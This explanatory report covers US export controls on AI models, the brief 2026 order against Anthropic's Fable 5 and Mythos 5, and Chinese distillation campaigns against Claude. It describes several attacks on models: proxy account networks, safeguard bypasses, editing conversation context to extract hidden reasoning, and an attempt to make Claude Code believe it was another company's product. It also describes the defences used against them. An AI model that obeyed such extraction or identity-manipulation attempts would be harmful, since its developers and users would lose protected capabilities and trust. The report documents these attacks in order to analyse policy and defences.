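The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091, for model weights, to the control list. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have been at five times the threshold, while DeepSeek's V3 used about one-thirtieth of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training computation as a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The Bureau left out weaker models because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

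BIS controlled weights because anyone who has them can more easily remove the safeguards a developer builds into a chatbot. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could be permanent. BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications covering most of the world. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could keep weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries, provided they met security standards. Their foreign employees could also work on the weights. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips under US control.

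The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) included a security standard for interfaces that could pass enough data to extract a model's weights within six months. Operators had to restrict such interfaces to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so its threshold would be roughly 127 kilobytes per second over six months (about 15.8 million seconds).

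BIS exempted all open-weight models. It knew of none trained with 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that, for the time being, the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time somebody released a stronger open one. BIS was trying to protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* is a little unfair when it compares the control to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. But if that lead is about eight months, as the British government assessment suggests, 4E091 would have protected a given set of weights for only about that long.

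The Diffusion Rule's entry controlling model weights protected none in practice, because BIS never enforced the rule. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026 and did not replace it with another control on weights.

### Does answering a query need a licence?

As of early December 2026, US export controls generally do not restrict remote access to AI models. An American developer may sell a model's answers to a customer in Shanghai without permission from BIS, because the controls apply to items and the customer doesn't receive one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

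| Transaction | What the customer has afterwards | US licence position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | A complete copy of the model | An export, but no licence requirement specific to weights |
| Renting out chips abroad | A model it trained itself, and no hardware | Chips need a licence if Chinese companies will get more than 12 million TPP |
| Selling answers | Text, code or images | No general licence requirement |

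BIS took the same view of remote software in its old advisory opinions on cloud computing, which are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even the Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on API access.

Some older limits do apply. A developer may not sell a model's answers to a party under blocking sanctions, and Americans need a licence to knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, even if they supply only a service. Whether a developer needs a licence could also depend on the content of an answer. The export regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this arguably covers some model outputs, such as those that enable cyberattacks. If so, a developer would have to know what its model will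 output before it could tell whether it needs a licence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly took a much broader view of its powers. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June had similar technical foundations. Fable 5 was public but had restrictions on sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of private notice that BIS could have sent Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model.

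"Foreign person" included people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to such a person as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

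The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which it has not published.

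The legal case for the order was weak. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians. It also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, but to use that power it still had to show that access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for this, that a user can distil the model from its answers, and responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export of the source code. If the possibility of reconstruction isn't enough for a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation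 should be.

The letter may not have covered ordinary users. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, it is prudent to stop access first and argue about the details later. This reasonably explains why officials would want the power to stop access, but it doesn't establish that they had it.

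A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement. About a week after the suit, he withdrew the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes him as saying that "a license is no longer required". DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. After the withdrawal, a court had little reason to decide whether access to a model is an export.

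Developers therefore don't need a licence, but they know that BIS could quickly require one by sending them a letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House hearing in July that BIS does not necessarily put such letters through the interagency process it uses for licences. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme that President Trump set up by executive order in June. Under that scheme, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. The White House has since completed the details but does not plan to publish them, and they apparently do not cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

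### The companies' own country and ownership rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of countries and territories where customers may use their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places not on its list. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could keep using them through data centres outside the country.

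A rule based on location does not stop a Chinese company from signing up through its Singapore office. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that gap in its terms by barring any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. This is a voluntary version of the headquarters test that BIS applies to chips. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

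### Selective release

Developers have gone further with models that have strong cyber capabilities, choosing who can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first Mythos preview to a small group of industry partners under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. When Commerce relaxed its order in June, Mythos 5 went to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day, at the government's request, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

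Limiting access to a small group of organisations makes checking much easier, since a developer can examine a few dozen organisations by hand but not hundreds of millions of accounts. But a hospital or a small software company outside the group has to defend itself with weaker tools. The arrangement is also temporary if other developers, including those that publish their weights, reach the same level within a year.

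### What identity and ownership checks can establish

A developer knows little more about an ordinary customer than a network address, a phone number and a payment card. These suggest where the customer is, although anyone can route a connection through another country, and they reveal almost nothing about nationality. A Canadian engineer working in Ohio looks the same as her American colleague, so Anthropic would have had to ask every user in the United States for proof of citizenship or residence to enforce the June order properly.

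A passport check combined with a live photograph can establish who opened an account, but not who uses it later or where the answers go. Proxy services depend on this weakness. When the customer is a business, the developer may see only that company's API key while thousands of people send queries through its product. Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to find every internal tool and automated agent that could call the restricted models, which suggests that many did not have a complete list.

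Ownership is even harder to check. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm, which owns 60 per cent of an Indonesian one. Under the step-by-step method OFAC uses for sanctions, the Indonesian firm is majority Chinese-owned, but multiplying the shares gives a Chinese stake of only 36 per cent. A 50-50 joint venture with a Chinese company would meet OFAC's threshold of 50 per cent or more but not Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 per cent, although Anthropic also bars companies that are under Chinese control in other ways. Any of these tests can give the wrong result if the registered shareholders are not the real owners.

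### Should the limits be law?

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that private rules vary by company. A company that turns away Chinese-owned customers loses revenue that a competitor with looser terms can take. Private penalties are also weak. A customer who breaks a developer's terms usually loses an account and can open another, whereas a violation of export law can bring a fine of twice the transaction's value and, if it was wilful, prison. A law would also restrain the government. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* objects that Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls without notice, a hearing or an appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process, and Anthropic has said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under those conditions.

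Opponents doubt that such a duty could work. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, where inspectors can check serial numbers and visit warehouses, and that a cloud service has none. The paper is right that it is hard to know who is behind an account, but its argument goes too far, because a developer, like a cloud company, can cut a customer off. The duty would mostly burden people who raise no concern. The June order cut off users in Britain and Japan as well as China, and foreign companies that depend on an American model now have a reason to keep an alternative ready.

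The availability of open-weight models is probably the best argument against a broad duty to verify users. A barred company can download one and run it on its own chips, where no American developer can see what it does. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For closed models, the most likely chokepoint is access to the few most capable ones, where the gap to open models matters most and developers already select their users. Verifying those users would be a small burden compared with checking the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot.

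Passing the Remote Access Security Act would not be enough to limit access to frontier models, because the act covers only controlled items and the control list has had no entry written for these models since 4E091 was deleted. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then at least know before a release whether their model was likely to need a licence.

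## Distillation through proxy accounts: the campaigns against Claude

Chinese developers cannot buy Claude from Anthropic, so those who want its answers in bulk have to use accounts in other people's names. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to improve their own models.

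### What the three companies wanted

MiniMax produced about four-fifths of the traffic, more than 13 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, the company wanted Claude's ability to carry out programming jobs on its own and to combine software tools. Anthropic identified MiniMax from its infrastructure and from request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query. The timing also matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed suggests that MiniMax had a standing system for collecting answers, in which engineers could easily change the model they were querying.

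Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. It sought much the same skills as MiniMax, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. It used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later in the campaign it focused on Claude's reasoning traces, the working Claude writes out before answering.

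DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their queries, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and also gave it finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to them. It also had Claude rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders in forms that a censor would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewritten questions to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

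Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

### The proxy business

A customer in China sends a query to a proxy service, also called a transfer station. The service forwards the query through one of the many accounts it has obtained outside China and passes back the reply. These services mainly attract start-ups and other professional users who want steadier access than a single bought account gives, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, one occupant said, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

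Many proxies charge a small fraction of what Anthropic does. Lenhard (2026) compared the prices of 49 of them in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. The ten cheapest each had a median discount of between 94 and 98 per cent from the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60.

Operators that charge 2 per cent of the official price must be getting their access without paying that price. Willison (2026) lists free trials, companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, stolen credit cards, and payments that the buyer later reverses. Some operators also cheat customers by charging for Claude and supplying a cheaper model, so a developer trying to distil Claude through a proxy may end up training on a weaker model's output. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study, examines this kind of substitution.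 Other operators sell records of their customers' conversations as training data, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian disputes the impression the American accusations can give that Chinese AI companies built the proxy networks for distillation. Cases in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), partly support her. One proxy served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone who used Claude to draft a grant application for virus research. A Chinese operator of deceptive dating apps also got its access through resellers. The market would therefore probably survive if every AI developer stopped using it.

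The size of the proxy market is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Neither number measures how many queries pass through the servers or what share of them is for distillation. Payments might be a better guide, since *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency helps the market run, and cryptocurrency leaves public transaction records. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

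Banning one account barely affects a business like this. In February Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Lenhard found that specialised merchants supply the proxies with accounts, so an operator can buy a replacement for a banned account instead of creating one. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts together.

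### Why a single query looks harmless

In its February post, Anthropic gave an example of the prompts it had seen, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A legitimate user could easily send the same prompt. The campaign was recognizable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

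Limits on each account would not have caught this kind of traffic. In ten days described in the September report, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which is less than many office workers send. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. No person types that much, but an automated coding assistant can send hundreds of queries in one job, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would also stop honest developers.

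### The reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its own accusation eleven days before Anthropic, in a memo to the House China committee. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

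In February 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group also reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini, Google's model, reveal its full reasoning. Google said it had recognised the attack in real time and limited what the sender could learn. In April Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of such attacks. Google's February report attributed the extraction attempts it saw more broadly, to private companies and researchers around the world.

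### Seven companies by September

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and far larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
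| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passed on requests from some users of coding tools and collected reasoning |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and cleaned it up for its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
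| MiniMax | not given | not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

The counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. DeepSeek went from 150,000 exchanges in its whole earlier campaign to more than 860,000 a day. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the periods differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic cannot attribute all of an account's traffic to one company after identifying one of its users.

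Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some people who used its models in coding tools. A developer that does this gives its customer a better answer and also gets a training example based on a real task, which is hard to invent. Tests of Kimi during those ten days may therefore partly reflect Claude's performance.

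The practice also sent sensitive data to an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the practice.

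Some of the detail in the report probably comes from the accused companies' use of Claude as a programming assistant. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop training environments. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a data-collection program has to show it the program. This evidence is stronger than traffic patterns because it can reveal what the company intended to do with Claude's answers.

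### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want reasoning traces most. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning still solved 71.8 per cent, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Without the student's score before training, it is impossible to say how much of the benefit the summaries removed.

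Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning and keeps the original encrypted. Distillers responded by trying to make the model repeat the hidden text. According to the September report, one company tested more than 12,000 requests. Nearly all failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

The newest defence, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, prevents API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from changing the earlier parts of a conversation. Attackers had been editing that context to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. Some honest developers edit it too and have had to update their software. Summaries of Claude's reasoning also affect honest customers, who can no longer read exactly how it reached a mistaken answer.

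### Classifiers, identity checks and their costs

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of distillation and block the ones they flag. They reportedly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests wrongly, but honest requests far outnumber dishonest ones. If Claude received 100 million honest requests and 1 million from distillers, and a classifier caught 90 per cent of the distillers' requests, it would block 900,000 requests correctly and up to 100,000 by mistake. As many as one in ten blocked requests would then come from an honest user. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest users also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

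Identity checks are more intrusive, so Anthropic uses them selectively. It may ask for verification when an account shows signs of reselling or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited the programmes for these groups most often. The drawback is that Anthropic wants these people as customers, and some of them have little paperwork to prove who they are.

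Detection also requires some loss of privacy. Anthropic can compare queries across thousands of accounts only if it keeps records of them, but some customers pay for an arrangement under which it stores nothing. The biology section of Anthropic's September report lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways researchers at state institutions evaded the company's controls.

The company has also given up revenue. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic (tokens are the word fragments by which developers bill). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Some of that money would probably have been lost anyway, since banks reverse payments from stolen cards. Developers still have a financial incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences cost money.

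### How well the defences work

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data harvested by distillers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The claims differ because a distiller who cannot extract the reasoning can still collect the answers. Both figures leave out any campaign that Anthropic has not noticed.

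Even a large reduction in traffic may leave enough exchanges to train on. A 90 per cent cut in Alibaba's traffic would still allow about 15 million exchanges in three months, nearly as many as the three companies together collected in the February case. Anthropic says distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

In one case, a defence did change a company's behaviour. Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The defence therefore protected Fable but diverted Zhipu to other models. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and urges other developers to adopt similar protections. It has seen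 no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is not open to the public. This suggests that limiting access to a short list of approved users is the most reliable protection, although it excludes nearly everyone else.

Outside researchers have had to test detection on artificial data, because no AI company has published a labelled record of real abuse. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated an AI company's traffic and trained a detector on it. On a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms, the detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real company's staff would have. Companies may therefore have better detectors than they can prove, but they can't be sure how much their detectors miss. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's figures for errors and harvested data.

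### Altering the answers

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. A language model chooses each word at random from a list of likely candidates. Antidistillation sampling shifts the odds slightly, so that a reader still gets a usable answer but a student model learns badly from it. Another technique adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that may later show up in the student model. A watermark can identify copying only after it has happened. In February Anthropic said it was developing measures to make its models' answers less useful to distillers without affecting legitimate customers.

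*DistillGuard* (2026) compared several ways of altering answers and found them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that antidistillation sampling looks effective or ineffective depending on how many queries the attacker is assumed to send, how much data it has, and how it uses the API. A test against a student model with a small budget is therefore weak evidence of how a defense would perform against Alibaba.

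Most tests also stop too early, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They measure the student model immediately after it has trained on the altered answers. A serious developer would then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by scoring its attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1. The paper argues that defences that seem to work before this step can fail after it.

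Another problem is that honest users get the altered answers as well, unless the developer already knows which accounts belong to distillers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way around this, aimed at networks of many accounts. Normally a distiller with *K* accounts that send *T* queries each gets *K* × *T* independent samples of the model's behaviour, and the gap between the student's performance in training and on new problems shrinks in proportion to

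1 / √(*K* × *T*).

With a hundred times as many accounts, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size. The proposed method links the random choices behind answers to similar questions, even when they come from different accounts. Each user still gets a normal answer, but the distiller's extra accounts add much less new information. The researchers tested the method on language and images, in one case spreading the queries over 50 accounts, far fewer than in a network of 20,000. A distiller could also still learn from questions that differ enough from one another.

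### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has published counts, descriptions and a few examples, but not the account records behind its attributions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that a particular account belonged to Moonshot or that the metadata matched the staff profiles. The February post does not give the period of the 16 million exchanges. The claim about MiniMax's proxy service is even harder to assess, because Anthropic says that the shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax and sells access only to American models, which by itself could describe many proxies.

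OpenAI's memo, which Just Security treats as corroboration of the pattern, supports the charge against DeepSeek, but it concerns OpenAI's own platform and cannot confirm Anthropic's numbers. Both companies also compete with the firms they accuse. In September, US security agencies, which have their own intelligence, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies but published little evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

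People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) asked in February where industry standard practice begins, and Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods such as distillation with misappropriation. Stolen cards and false identities are easier to judge, since using them would be fraud even if the buyer never trained a model on Claude's answers.

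The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo. DeepSeek had addressed the earlier suspicions about R1 in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on synthetic data, but that web pages in the training set contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Mahmood nevertheless told the House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and referred to the company's description of how it used external data.

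## Kimi K3 and the dispute over how much distillation contributes

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later the White House accused the company of using answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build it. Until then, Anthropic had mostly reported the number of accounts and exchanges involved in copying. The White House was now claiming that the copying had produced a particular model, which mattered because K3 was a good one.

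### How good K3 is

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each word. Moonshot released the weights for download at the end of July. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it reports close scores.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
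| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's post and found K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests and ran K3 in its own coding software on several of them, so differences of a point or two mean little. K3 and Fable 5 also score close together on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, at 158 and 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) from the Washington think tank SCSP.

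The gap was much wider in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, two government institutes, tested K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that let them run arbitrary code, while K3 failed to do so with any. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got much less help with hacking from them.

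The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak result. This is reasonable because the public version of Fable restricts sensitive cybersecurity work, and a model trained on Fable's answers can't learn from answers Fable never gave. But a company that had copied nothing and focused on coding and office work might produce the same scores. The weakness also didn't last across the Chinese industry. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu must have reached that level through its own work, other models' answers, or both.

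### Fifteen days

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made the accusation on X on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, some of them in Thailand. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not say how the government knew. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made the alleged distillation possible.

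Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other AI specialists called the charge "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

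Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release in June. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and switched it off three days later, after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, was already criticising that order on the day Xian gives for the release. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers for three days in June and another two weeks in July.

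Moonshot also would not have needed to train a whole model in that time, because developers add particular skills only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It could have finished pretraining K3 in the spring, gathered answers from Fable between 9 and 12 June, and had nearly five weeks left to train on them.

The reply doesn't refute the charge, but given the timing, Fable can have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training, and that work would have been rushed. Older Claude models are a more plausible source, since Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Moonshot was also strong before Fable existed. In November 2025, CAISI, the American one of the two institutes that tested K3, judged the company's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model.

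Some of the Fable traffic may have been unrelated to training. Moonshot's launch post includes long programming tests of Fable, at least one run by a third party. Such tests would look much like distillation to Anthropic, and a developer could later train on the transcripts.

### What "watermarks" might mean

The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models. He did not explain what he meant by "watermarks". MeriTalk reports that he also threatened sanctions in the interview.

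He may have meant it loosely. Some models introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, or overuse the same phrases as those chatbots. This is weak evidence of a distillation campaign, because a model can pick up these traits from chatbot-written web pages in its training data, as DeepSeek said its model had.

A watermark in the technical sense would be far better evidence. Before the teacher picks each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, and the teacher slightly favours one of them. A student trained on enough of the teacher's text inherits a faint version of the preference. Suppose an investigator who has the key gets K3 to write 10,000 words. If K3 never learned from the marked text, about 5,000 of them should fall in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of

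√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. Real tests have to discard repeated phrases, which would otherwise inflate the count. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that investigators who have the student's weights can detect such traces even if only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

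Anyone can download K3's weights, so an independent laboratory could run this test without the government publishing the key. If Bessent meant a real watermark, he has evidence that others could confirm, but no such test result is public.

### The joint advisory

In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). They said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" since at least late 2024, and judged that distillation was the "critical core" of their development.

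In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) calls the advisory's company-level detail "unusually specific". The agencies wrote that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3. StepFun distilled coding skills from Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4, and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product.

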